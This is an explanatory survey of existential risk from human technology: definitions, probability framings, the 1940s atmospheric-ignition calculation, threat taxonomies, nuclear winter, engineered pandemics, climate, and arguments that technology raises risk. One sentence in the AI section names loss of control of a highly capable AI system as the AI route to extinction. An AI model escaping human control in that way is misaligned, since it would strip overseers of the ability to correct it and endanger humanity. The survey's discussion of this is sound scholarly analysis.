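# Pessimistic and optimistic framings of existential risk from human technology

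## What existential risk is, and what makes a framing pessimistic or optimistic

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for a desirable future. No such catastrophe has happened. Most scholars of the subject think that natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes pose little risk over the next century, and that the serious risks come from human technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, and advanced artificial intelligence. They disagree about how serious these risks are and how to talk about them.

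In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. This widely quoted figure drew headlines, and *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) reports that the Australian politician Andrew Leigh later mentioned it in a speech. Although the figure sounds pessimistic, Ord said in an interview that hope for the future had inspired the book (*Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). The two need not conflict, because people use the word "pessimism" in this debate to mean several different things.

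### A short history of the field

The fear that people might destroy themselves with their own inventions became a scientific concern with nuclear weapons. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In 1955 the Russell–Einstein Manifesto warned that nuclear war could end the human species, and it led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to reduce the danger of war. Former members of the Manhattan Project were involved with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which maintains the Doomsday Clock. These warnings mostly concerned a single kind of weapon. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, grouped nuclear war with asteroid impacts, man-made viruses, self-replicating nanotechnology and badly programmed superintelligence as one class of risk with its own problems. He complained that scholars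 had written less about existential risk than about the life-habits of the dung fly.

Oxford opened the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, with Bostrom as director, and Cambridge established its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. The field grew close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and that provided some of its funding. Later, a number of scholars in the field turned against what they called its techno-utopian core: the belief that a maximally developed technological future would be enormously valuable, that missing it would be a catastrophe, and that people today have a duty to secure it. They called for a wider range of theories and more democratic ways of deciding which risks matter. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, after what the institute described as mounting administrative difficulties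 with the Faculty of Philosophy.

### Which outcomes count

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A disaster is "endurable" if the people it strikes can recover from it or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them beyond recovery. Existential risks are both global and terminal. The paper defines them as risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but neither meets the definition because humanity could eventually recover.

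Extinction is therefore only one way to meet the definition. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists three others, all of which depend on what he calls technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- Under permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never gets there, for example because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
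- Under flawed realisation, humanity gets there in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Under subsequent ruination, humanity gets there with good prospects and then loses them for good.

"Humanity" here means intelligent life that originates on Earth, so a species that changed itself beyond recognition would not count as extinct. The definition therefore depends on a judgment about what makes a future valuable. Someone who sees nothing terrible in a contented, permanently pre-industrial world will count fewer outcomes as catastrophes than Bostrom does, and should estimate a lower risk from the same facts.

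The word "potential" also makes Bostrom's definition hard to apply in some cases. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, and it is unclear whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. On this definition, the takeover is a catastrophe as soon as it happens, and if the last chance of escape later disappears, that is a second one. Philosophers have not settled on a definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether loss of potential or loss of expected value is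 the better test, and which kind of probability the second test should use. The definitions agree in most cases, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to say "extinction risk" whenever they mean only extinction.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, which humanity might survive and recover from. Authors set the lower limit differently; one threshold is the death of a tenth of the world's population. Some critics think it is a mistake to focus on the narrower category of existential risk. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so pushed mass suffering on a planetary scale into a lesser class. This objection concerns which disasters deserve attention, not how probable extinction is. A disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity is at least as probable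 as one that kills everybody, and may be far more probable, so readers have good reason to check which outcome an estimate refers to.

The last division is by cause, between natural risks and anthropogenic risks, which arise from human activity. Bostrom separates them because humanity has lived with natural risks for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that they are unlikely to end it in the next hundred, but it has no comparable record of surviving new technologies. The lack of a record removes one reason for confidence, but it does not show that the new risks are large.

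### One century and many

Estimates of existential risk usually cover a single century. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) distinguishes this per-century risk from cumulative risk, the probability that a catastrophe happens at least once in *N* centuries. If the risk in each century is a constant *r*, the chance of surviving all *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*N*, and the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

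If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity has an 80% chance of getting through one century. Its chance of getting through ten, and so lasting a thousand years, is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | about 1 in 5 billion |
| One in six | 16% | about 1 in 80 million |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% |

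Small annual risks also add up over time. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. Bostrom points out that this comes to 9.5% over a century.

Few people who give a high estimate of existential risk for this century expect the risk to stay constant. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that humanity cannot survive many centuries at the present level of risk, so the dangerous period must end soon, either because people bring the risk down or because they fail and catastrophe follows. The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Two people can agree on a 20% risk for this century, yet the one who accepts this hypothesis may expect a future of millions of years while the one who rejects it expects a very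 short one. Thorstad uses this difference to question how valuable it is to reduce the risk.

### What "probability" means here

Some probabilities come from counting how often something happens over a long run, so they are observed frequencies or close to them. For example, Ord puts the chance of a collision with an asteroid more than ten kilometres across at about one in 1.5 million for an average century. Astronomers have found, as far as they can tell, all the asteroids of that size that pass near the Earth.

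There is no such run of past cases for a war fought with engineered viruses, or for the arrival of machines more capable than people. A probability in these cases is a degree of belief, a number for how strongly someone expects the event given what they know. Bostrom says this number should be the one that an ideally reasonable observer would give on the evidence now available. He compares the situation to a dark cave that may contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell. Physicists now know that the atomic test of 1945 could not have ignited the atmosphere, but Bostrom still counts it as the first existential risk made by humans, because nobody could be certain at the time.

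A single estimate often mixes the two meanings. After astronomers traced the paths of the large asteroids and found none on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years, the reasonable estimate of the chance of an impact this century fell to a hundredth of the long-run average or less. The asteroids' paths had not changed, but astronomers knew more about them. Nobody is sure that an impact of that size would kill everyone, so estimating the risk of extinction from the risk of collision also takes judgement.

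Ord's one in six is a degree of belief. He calls it his best guess, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that such figures show "the right order of magnitude" and are neither precise nor completely objective. Pointing out that nobody has measured the risk, or that humanity is still here, therefore doesn't refute his estimate. But a degree of belief can be badly supported, so anyone who states one should give reasons for it, and someone else with the same evidence may reasonably give a lower number.

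### Three things that people call pessimism

Sometimes "pessimistic" refers only to a high probability, not to a mood or attitude. Thorstad labels a 20% risk per century "pessimistic" and a 1% risk "more optimistic", and he calls the view that the risk this century is very high "existential risk pessimism". By the same measure, Bostrom was a pessimist in 2002, when he wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, though he presented this as his subjective opinion.

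People also call a presentation pessimistic when it puts the loss first. A one in six chance of catastrophe is also a five in six chance of avoiding it, so the same estimate can be framed either way. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* quotes Ord's one in six figure next to a remark by the cosmologist Martin Rees, who called Russian roulette a "blazingly foolish" gamble. Ord uses the same image for the same threat, but more hopefully, to draw attention to how much of the risk people can change. If people go on mostly ignoring the danger, he told Wiblin and colleagues, there are something like two bullets in the gun, a risk of about one in three. He expects humanity to remove one of them, and thinks that with enough effort it could remove both.

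The remaining sense is distrust of technology itself, the belief that technical progress does more harm than good or that people would be better off with less of it. Its opposite, techno-optimism, is the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad.

A high estimate of existential risk can go with a favourable view of technology, as it does in Bostrom's work. His probabilities are high, and he traces most of the danger to technology, but he wrote in 2002 that "we should not blame civilization or technology" for it. He also favoured getting superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers. His 2013 paper compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. Saving fuel would keep it hovering a little longer before it crashed, so the best course is to keep up enough thrust to leave the Earth's gravity. He hopes for a vast future, with at least 10^16 human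 lives if people never leave the Earth and many more if they do. Part of his defence of technology follows from his definition of existential disaster, which includes a permanent halt in technological development. He argues that without technology the chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil, but this is true by that definition and is not evidence of how dangerous a simpler society would be.

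The reverse combination, distrusting technology but giving extinction a very low probability, is just as coherent. A critic might think that electronic surveillance and automated weapons will make most people's lives worse, but that billions of people spread over every continent would be extremely hard to wipe out. Someone else might accept a low probability and still emphasize how much would be lost. Bostrom wrote that a risk of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake.

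People who call a claim about existential risk "too pessimistic" may be objecting to its estimate of the risk or to how it presents that estimate. Answering an objection to the estimate requires evidence about the threats. An objection to the presentation raises the question of whether the wording has distorted anyone's judgement, and it can be fair even when the estimate is right.

### Existential hope

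Most of the field's vocabulary describes things to avoid, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord add terms for things to hope for. Alongside existential catastrophe, they define existential eucatastrophe, an event after which there is much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the origin of life on Earth was probably an existential eucatastrophe, and that an escape from the totalitarian regime in their example would be another. Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, and they call the chance of an existential eucatastrophe "existential hope".

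Bostrom's definition compares outcomes with the best future humanity could reach, so failing to achieve something wonderful already counts as a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept the logic but find it an unnatural way to think, since people reason more easily about events than about things that never happen. They also associate existential risk with efforts to identify and avert particular threats, and existential hope with efforts to steer towards a world that is well prepared for whatever comes.

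Existential hope is a change of framing that doesn't imply any particular estimate of the risk. A person can speak of hope and still think the chance of catastrophe is one in six, as Ord does.

### The claim to be tested

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews states this accurately in its review of the book, but people often simplify it. Headlines have turned it into the chance of human extinction, which is narrower. Ord also includes an irrevocable collapse of civilisation, and he dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come later. If the climate passed a point of no return in this century and civilisation ended in the next, he would count the catastrophe as part of this century's risk. His figure also allows for the precautions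 he expects people to take, which is why it is half his estimate for business as usual.

Once the outcome is defined, a reader who wants to judge the claim has to list the technologies that could cause it and ask how each would do so. The reader then has to weigh general arguments that technology raises or lowers the risk, and estimate the risks from historical records and models where possible and from expert judgement otherwise. These estimates make it possible to rank the threats and work out how much reducing them is worth. The reader should then check whether fear or hope has distorted the result. Advanced AI should be taken through all of these steps separately, since Ord assigns it the largest single share of his one in six.

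## Listing the threats from technology

Researchers identify threats in several ways, and the method affects what evidence could later remove a threat from the list. A physics calculation can sometimes rule out an accident for good, but no calculation can rule out a war or a deliberate attack. For most technologies that people now worry about, the evidence that they could cause a global catastrophe is much stronger than the evidence that they could kill everyone.

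### How a threat gets onto the list

Scientists identify some threats through theory, by asking what the known laws of nature would allow. This can reveal a possible disaster before anyone has built the machine that might cause it. In the 1940s, physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and others later studied the risks of particle colliders in the same way.

Researchers identify other threats by extrapolation, starting with a harm that has already happened and asking what a larger version would do. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives the figures behind the fear of engineered disease. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and by one estimate, epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. Several leading states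 have run large biological weapons programmes, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members hoped to kill nearly everyone outside it, tried to make an anthrax weapon. These cases make it reasonable to fear that a designed disease could be worse than a natural one, but they don't show how much worse.

Horizon scanning is a search for early signs of new dangers, usually by a panel of experts from different fields. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, list it as one of the field's common methods. *What could go wrong?* describes a related approach that the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction used for a 2023 report, which drew its hazards from a literature review and surveys of experts. A panel can notice dangers that fall between disciplines, but its list depends on who its members are. By Sundaram and Mani's count, authors in the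 United States and Britain account for about 65% of the published literature on these risks, and authors in Africa about 1%.

Researchers also write scenarios that work forward from a first event. In a familiar one, nuclear war sets cities on fire, soot rises high into the atmosphere, and famine follows. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes two disease scenarios that Gopal and colleagues wrote in 2023. In the "wildfire" scenario, outbreaks disrupt food, water, power and policing until civilisation collapses. In the "stealth" scenario, an infection reaches most of humanity before anyone has symptoms. A good scenario shows that a chain of events is coherent, but not that it is probable. Each extra step makes the chain less probable, even when the added detail makes it easier to believe.

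### The atmosphere that did not burn

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might destroy the world by accident. As Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) explains, Teller thought the heat of the explosion might make hydrogen atoms in the air and water fuse into helium. The energy released would cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

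His colleagues disagreed about how seriously to take this. Hans Bethe dismissed it at once. According to the writer Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton thought work on the bomb should stop if there was even the slightest chance of it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

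Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 paper, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

A fire of this kind can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The most worrying reaction is between two nitrogen nuclei. The heated air loses energy mainly through radiation, which fast electrons give off as they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.

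Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overstated the danger. They assumed, for example, that nuclei would react whenever they touched and that the energy released would stay where it was produced. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety margin shrank as the temperature rose, which the physicists found disquieting. But only a bomb far larger than any then planned, with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, could heat enough air to the temperatures that worried them. In a volume that large, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, an effect called Compton scattering.

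The paper still ended with the caution that some "less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and the experiments were few.

The scientists may not have relied on this exact argument before the first atomic test, in July 1945. Hackaday dates the report to about six months before the test, but the surviving paper is from August 1946. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, unpublished report in 1943. People at the test site were still joking about the idea. Enrico Fermi reportedly offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy New Mexico or the whole world. James Conant, one of the officials in charge of the project, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he had expected.

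In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater nuclear test might ignite the sea, and in 1975 a radiation physicist, H. C. Dudley, again raised the danger that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Four years later Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. They calculated that an ocean would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the Earth's oceans contain, and that even then igniting it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

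Few threats can be ruled out so conclusively. This one could be because the answer depended on physical quantities that scientists could measure or overestimate to be safe, and that nobody's decisions could change. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the danger of the hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour and not in physics, which is also true of most of the remaining threats.

### Three ways of sorting the threats

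Scholars sort these threats in different ways, and the choice affects what a reader notices. Nuclear war appears in all three schemes below, but for different reasons.

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts threats by outcome. A "bang" is a sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that makes humanity extinct. The other three classes are early versions of outcomes in his 2013 list. A "crunch" roughly corresponds to permanent stagnation, a "shriek" to flawed realisation, and a "whimper" to subsequent ruination. In 2002 he defined these three by whether people become what he calls posthuman, a far more capable form of life, rather than by technological maturity.

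Bostrom listed nuclear war among the bangs. But a war whose survivors never rebuilt would be a crunch, and a war from which civilisation recovered would not be an existential catastrophe. Anyone who uses this scheme has to say which outcome they mean. The scheme doesn't cover how a war would lead to one outcome rather than another, or what people could do to prevent it.

In 2018 Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, proposed sorting scenarios by mechanism. They ask three things about each scenario:

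- which critical system it would disrupt, meaning a system that people need in order to survive in their present form, from the cells of the body to the global food supply;
- how the damage would spread around the world, for example on the wind, through air travel, or by copying itself as a virus does;
- how people would fail to prevent or limit it, whether as individuals, as institutions, or in dealings between states.

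Smoke from a nuclear war would block sunlight, and the food system would fail. An asteroid impact or a supervolcano would starve people in much the same way. Not preventing a nuclear war would be mostly a failure of governments and the agreements between them. A list that separates natural from human causes makes it easy to miss that a way to produce food without sunlight would help with all three threats, while disarmament would help only with nuclear war.

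Avin and colleagues caution that a measure does not deserve priority just because it would help in several scenarios, since its cost, effectiveness and the probability of each scenario also matter. They also found their question about failures hard to answer in a table. A pandemic that began because a country neglected to monitor animal diseases could damage the same systems and spread in the same way as one that began with a laboratory escape, but preventing them would take different policies. The scheme covers global catastrophes, so it can show how a war might starve much of humanity without showing that it could starve everyone.

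Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, sort by weakness. They write existential risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the source of the harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. If the formula is right, halving any one of the three halves the risk, and removing any one eliminates it. But nobody has a scale for measuring them, so the formula is more useful as a reminder of where to look for risks than for calculating them.

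Liu and colleagues divide vulnerabilities and exposures into four kinds. "Ontological" ones come from what humans are or where they live, "passive" ones from people failing to act, and "active" ones from people acting badly. "Intentional" ones are created on purpose. In a nuclear war, the explosions and smoke would be the hazard. People's dependence on food that needs sunlight is probably ontological, a lack of food reserves would be passive, and a badly designed system for detecting attacks would be active. A government that leaves its own cities undefended, so that its rival has no reason to fear a first strike, creates an intentional exposure.

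This scheme shows that even a country with no influence over the nuclear powers can lower its risk, for example by storing food. But almost any defect in a society can count as a vulnerability, so the scheme gives little guidance on where to stop listing them.

### How strong the evidence is for each threat

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages: something starts to cause damage, the damage grows into a global catastrophe, and the catastrophe reaches everyone. The evidence is usually weakest for the last stage. Humans live in a wide range of environments, and Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in all of them and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

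#### Nuclear war

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023. In a nuclear war, the main danger to countries far from the fighting is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities and oilfields rises into the upper atmosphere, dims the sun for years and ruins harvests.

Scientists disagree about how bad this would be. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues predicted in 2019 that the fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder consequences. Estimates of lost harvests and deaths depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, so even a perfect model of the world's food supply couldn't settle the disagreement.

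The dispute matters a great deal for how many people would die, but much less for whether humanity would survive. Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion of the world's roughly 8 billion people alive. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, although it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with anything else. A claim that nuclear war could end the species therefore needs a further argument about what would happen to the survivors.

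#### Engineered pandemics and mirror life

Disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Ó hÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, because the disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them.

Engineered diseases worry researchers more than natural ones because a designer might combine traits that rarely occur together in nature. Advances in biology are also reducing the money, skill and equipment that a small group would need to make one. Experts disagree widely about the risk. In 2017 Millett and Snyder-Beattie judged the chance that an engineered agent would be the main cause of extinction "extremely low", though they did not rule it out. Ord puts the risk at one in 30 for the coming century, which may be higher partly because his definition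 includes more than extinction.

Mirror life is a newer concern. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same form of the main ones. Biologists have discussed building "mirror bacteria" from the opposite forms. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research towards them, arguing that such bacteria would probably resist the organisms that normally eat bacteria and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. As with atmospheric ignition, scientists identified this danger from theory before anyone had built the technology. Unlike most diseases, mirror bacteria might harm crops and wild species as well as people, so it is clearer how they could lead to the last stage. But the argument depends on how they would behave in real ecosystems, which is much harder to calculate than the energy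 balance of heated air.

#### Climate change

Climate change differs from the other threats because it is already happening, and few scientists doubt that it could cause great harm worldwide. In its most recent major assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would likely cause 2.5 to 4°C of warming. Because this range is narrower than earlier ones, the most extreme warming now looks less probable.

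In one climate model, certain low clouds broke up when carbon dioxide reached about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times the present level, and this added another 8°C of warming. The researchers stressed that the result was very uncertain. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Kemp and colleagues reply that researchers have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored", and that warming could make other threats worse. Both positions may be right, because Ord and MacAskill's conclusion covers only the direct risk.

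In 2018 Kareiva and Carranza found that researchers increasingly doubted that the loss of species threatens human existence. They argued that civilisation would survive except under unlikely conditions, such as the loss of 90% of biodiversity.

#### Artificial intelligence and technologies not yet invented

Ó hÉigeartaigh regards losing control of a highly capable AI system as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction, though many leading researchers consider such an outcome highly unlikely.

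The last entry on the list is technology that has not been invented yet, so it has no known mechanism. Humans invented their most destructive technologies quite recently, and there is no reason to think they have finished. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that future inventions "plausibly represent the greatest direct risk of human extinction". This is a reasonable inference from the last hundred years, but nobody can test it as Konopinski tested Teller's idea, because an unknown technology has no energy balance to calculate and no past outbreaks to count. Its place on the list therefore depends entirely on how far the past is a guide to the future. The same inference could also apply to inventions that protect people, which a list of threats leaves out.

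### Where lists mislead

Listing threats one per line suggests that they are separate. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) argue that treating them as separate confuses hazards with risks. A nuclear arsenal is a hazard, but the size of the catastrophe it could cause also depends on the state of the world when people use it. They suggest speaking of global catastrophic risk in the singular, with many contributing factors.

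Besides hazards and vulnerabilities, another contributor to risk is amplification, the process by which a catastrophe grows much larger than its first impact. In March 2021 a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and disrupted trade worth billions of dollars. A nuclear war that cooled the planet could starve people in countries that no bomb had hit. Governments that restricted food exports to protect their own citizens would then push prices up elsewhere.

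Arnscheidt and colleagues think that the world has become more vulnerable to very large shocks because it is more connected, relies on fewer crops and suppliers, and depends more on technology that no single person understands. Connection can prevent many small disasters but make a huge one more likely. To illustrate this, they borrow the image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties them all together, each ladder is less likely to fall, but if one does, they all do. Trade similarly relieves local food shortages but can also spread a failure around the world.

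The other contributor is latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war then stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly, so the defence against climate change would have made the war more dangerous.

Latent risk also explains how a catastrophe could lead to extinction without making the Earth uninhabitable. After a global collapse, people might be unable to industrialise again because earlier generations had used up the easily reached fossil fuels. Small, scattered groups might become too few to cooperate or to sustain a population, and die out. Arnscheidt and colleagues admit that any reasoning about a world after collapse is speculative, and some factors might help survivors recover, such as being able to take metals from ruined cities instead of mining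 them. Ó hÉigeartaigh agrees that catastrophes may combine, and says that people recovering from nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. But he still considers total extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats together. Interactions between threats are a good reason to distrust a list that treats each one alone, but nobody has yet shown how much they add to the risk of extinction.

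Vivid threats also draw attention away from dull ones. Liu and colleagues call slow declines "boring apocalypses" when no single event would look like the end of the world. Weak institutions or widespread distrust of authorities could leave people unable to respond to a danger they might otherwise have survived. Liu and colleagues also worry about easy remedies. A government might pay for more vaccine production, conclude that it has dealt with pandemics, and put off the harder work of reforming its institutions. They suggest that slow declines may be more probable than spectacular catastrophes. This is hard to check because a gradual decline has no clear beginning and no single event whose probability experts could estimate. Slow declines deserve closer study because they are easy to overlook, but that isn't evidence that the danger is large.

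A list of threats may not explain how its entries were chosen or what was left out. The United States' Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 gives pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies as examples. Sundaram and Mani find the criteria for this selection unclear.

A list of threats is more informative if it keeps the rejected ones and gives the reason for each. Physicists dropped atmospheric ignition after calculating that a nuclear explosion would not cause it. For half a century some writers feared that population growth would bring down civilisation, but researchers increasingly expect the world's population to peak and begin to fall within this century. Other threats, such as nanotechnology, have lost prominence without being as clearly refuted. A list of only current threats doesn't show how many earlier ones proved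 groundless, or whether people dropped them because of evidence or because their attention had moved elsewhere.

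## Weighing the arguments that technology raises the risk

There are four general arguments that technology raises existential risk, none of which depends on a particular weapon or disease. They matter most for technologies that nobody has invented yet, because researchers cannot examine how those would do harm.

### The missing track record

Bostrom separated natural risks from anthropogenic ones because the latter lack a track record. Humanity's survival for about 200,000 years suggests that natural risk is low, but the most dangerous technologies are less than a century old, so that survival provides almost no evidence about their risk. Technology could therefore pose a much higher risk than nature does. Ord goes further, telling the Los Angeles Review of Books that the risks humanity poses to itself rose above the natural background when people developed the atomic bomb. Supporting that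 claim requires evidence about the bomb itself.

Too few years have passed since the first atomic test in July 1945 for humanity's survival to put a useful upper limit on the risk. Humanity would have had a 57% chance of surviving those 81 years if the risk of extinction had been 50% per century, and a 99% chance if it had been 1%. Survival is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, because it is less than twice as likely at 1% as at 50%.

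A critic can object that the record is short only if one starts counting in 1945, since people have always invented things. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), writes that no civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, though he allows that some local populations, such as the people of Easter Island, may have ruined themselves by cutting down their forests. The usual reply is that nobody could have killed all of humanity with ploughs or sailing ships, so their record is no guide to inventions that might. This is a good reply, but it assumes that some modern technologies could kill everyone, and for most of them the evidence is weakest on that point.

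Near misses offer some further evidence. Bostrom cites a 2013 study that used them to estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy thought the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability was very low throughout. All these judgements concern nuclear war, which most of humanity might survive.

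### Power without wisdom

The second argument is that people are gaining power faster than they are learning to use it safely. *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), by the computer scientist Bill Joy, quotes a version from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagines intelligent species on many planets discovering science and quickly acquiring the means to change their worlds. Some set limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. His figure isn't comparable with Ord's one in six, because a civilisation can fall without humanity losing its future.

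Ord states the premises most clearly. He argues that technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself, while its wisdom (its maturity, foresight and ability to coordinate) has grown "only falteringly, if at all". The risk, in his view, rises as this gap widens. In the passage reproduced in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he concludes that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, permanently lose its potential. He calls this period the precipice, and The Irish Times reports that he dates it from the Trinity atomic test of 16 July 1945.

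"In all likelihood" is consistent with one in six, though it may sound much stronger. One in six is the risk for a single century, and Ord's business-as-usual figure of one in three would add up to about 87% if it applied in each of five centuries.

The premise that humanity gained the power to destroy itself in 1945 is open to doubt. The United States had only a few atomic bombs that year and could not have wiped out humanity with them. The existential danger at the Trinity test was the small chance that physicists were wrong to conclude it would not ignite the atmosphere. The year 1945 therefore marks the start of a growth in destructive power, and it is still uncertain whether that power is now great enough to kill everyone.

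The premise about wisdom is hard to test because nobody has a scale for measuring it. Bostrom's paper contains evidence on both sides. The nuclear powers spent well over ten trillion dollars on their arsenals and, after decades of effort, achieved only limited disarmament. Yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, only nine have them, and governments successfully dealt with ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol. Whether someone judges humanity foolish or capable of learning will depend on which of these examples they start from.

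We also have no other civilisations to compare with ours. The absence of visible aliens could mean that very few technological species ever arose, though some people take it as a sign that such species destroy themselves. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) opens with a 1978 passage in which Sagan called such despair "quite premature".

Humanity also needs only enough wisdom to restrain the use of each dangerous technology, not wisdom that matches its power in general. That may be much easier for some technologies than for others. For example, if a bomb takes a large industrial programme to build, governments have few potential builders to watch.

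### Destruction by small groups

Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that this advantage would disappear. He argued that the weapons of mass destruction of the twentieth century required rare materials, protected information or large-scale activity. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need none of these, so individuals could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, the products of these technologies, such as a virus or a tiny machine, might also copy themselves after their release. Some people would use such means if they had them. Joy's example was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign. Joy wrote that it was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

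Joy's conclusion that this raises the risk of extinction depends on defences failing, which he expected. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a protective network of nanomachines that would work like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He believed the only realistic course was "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention extended to other countries. The model is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly kept a large programme.

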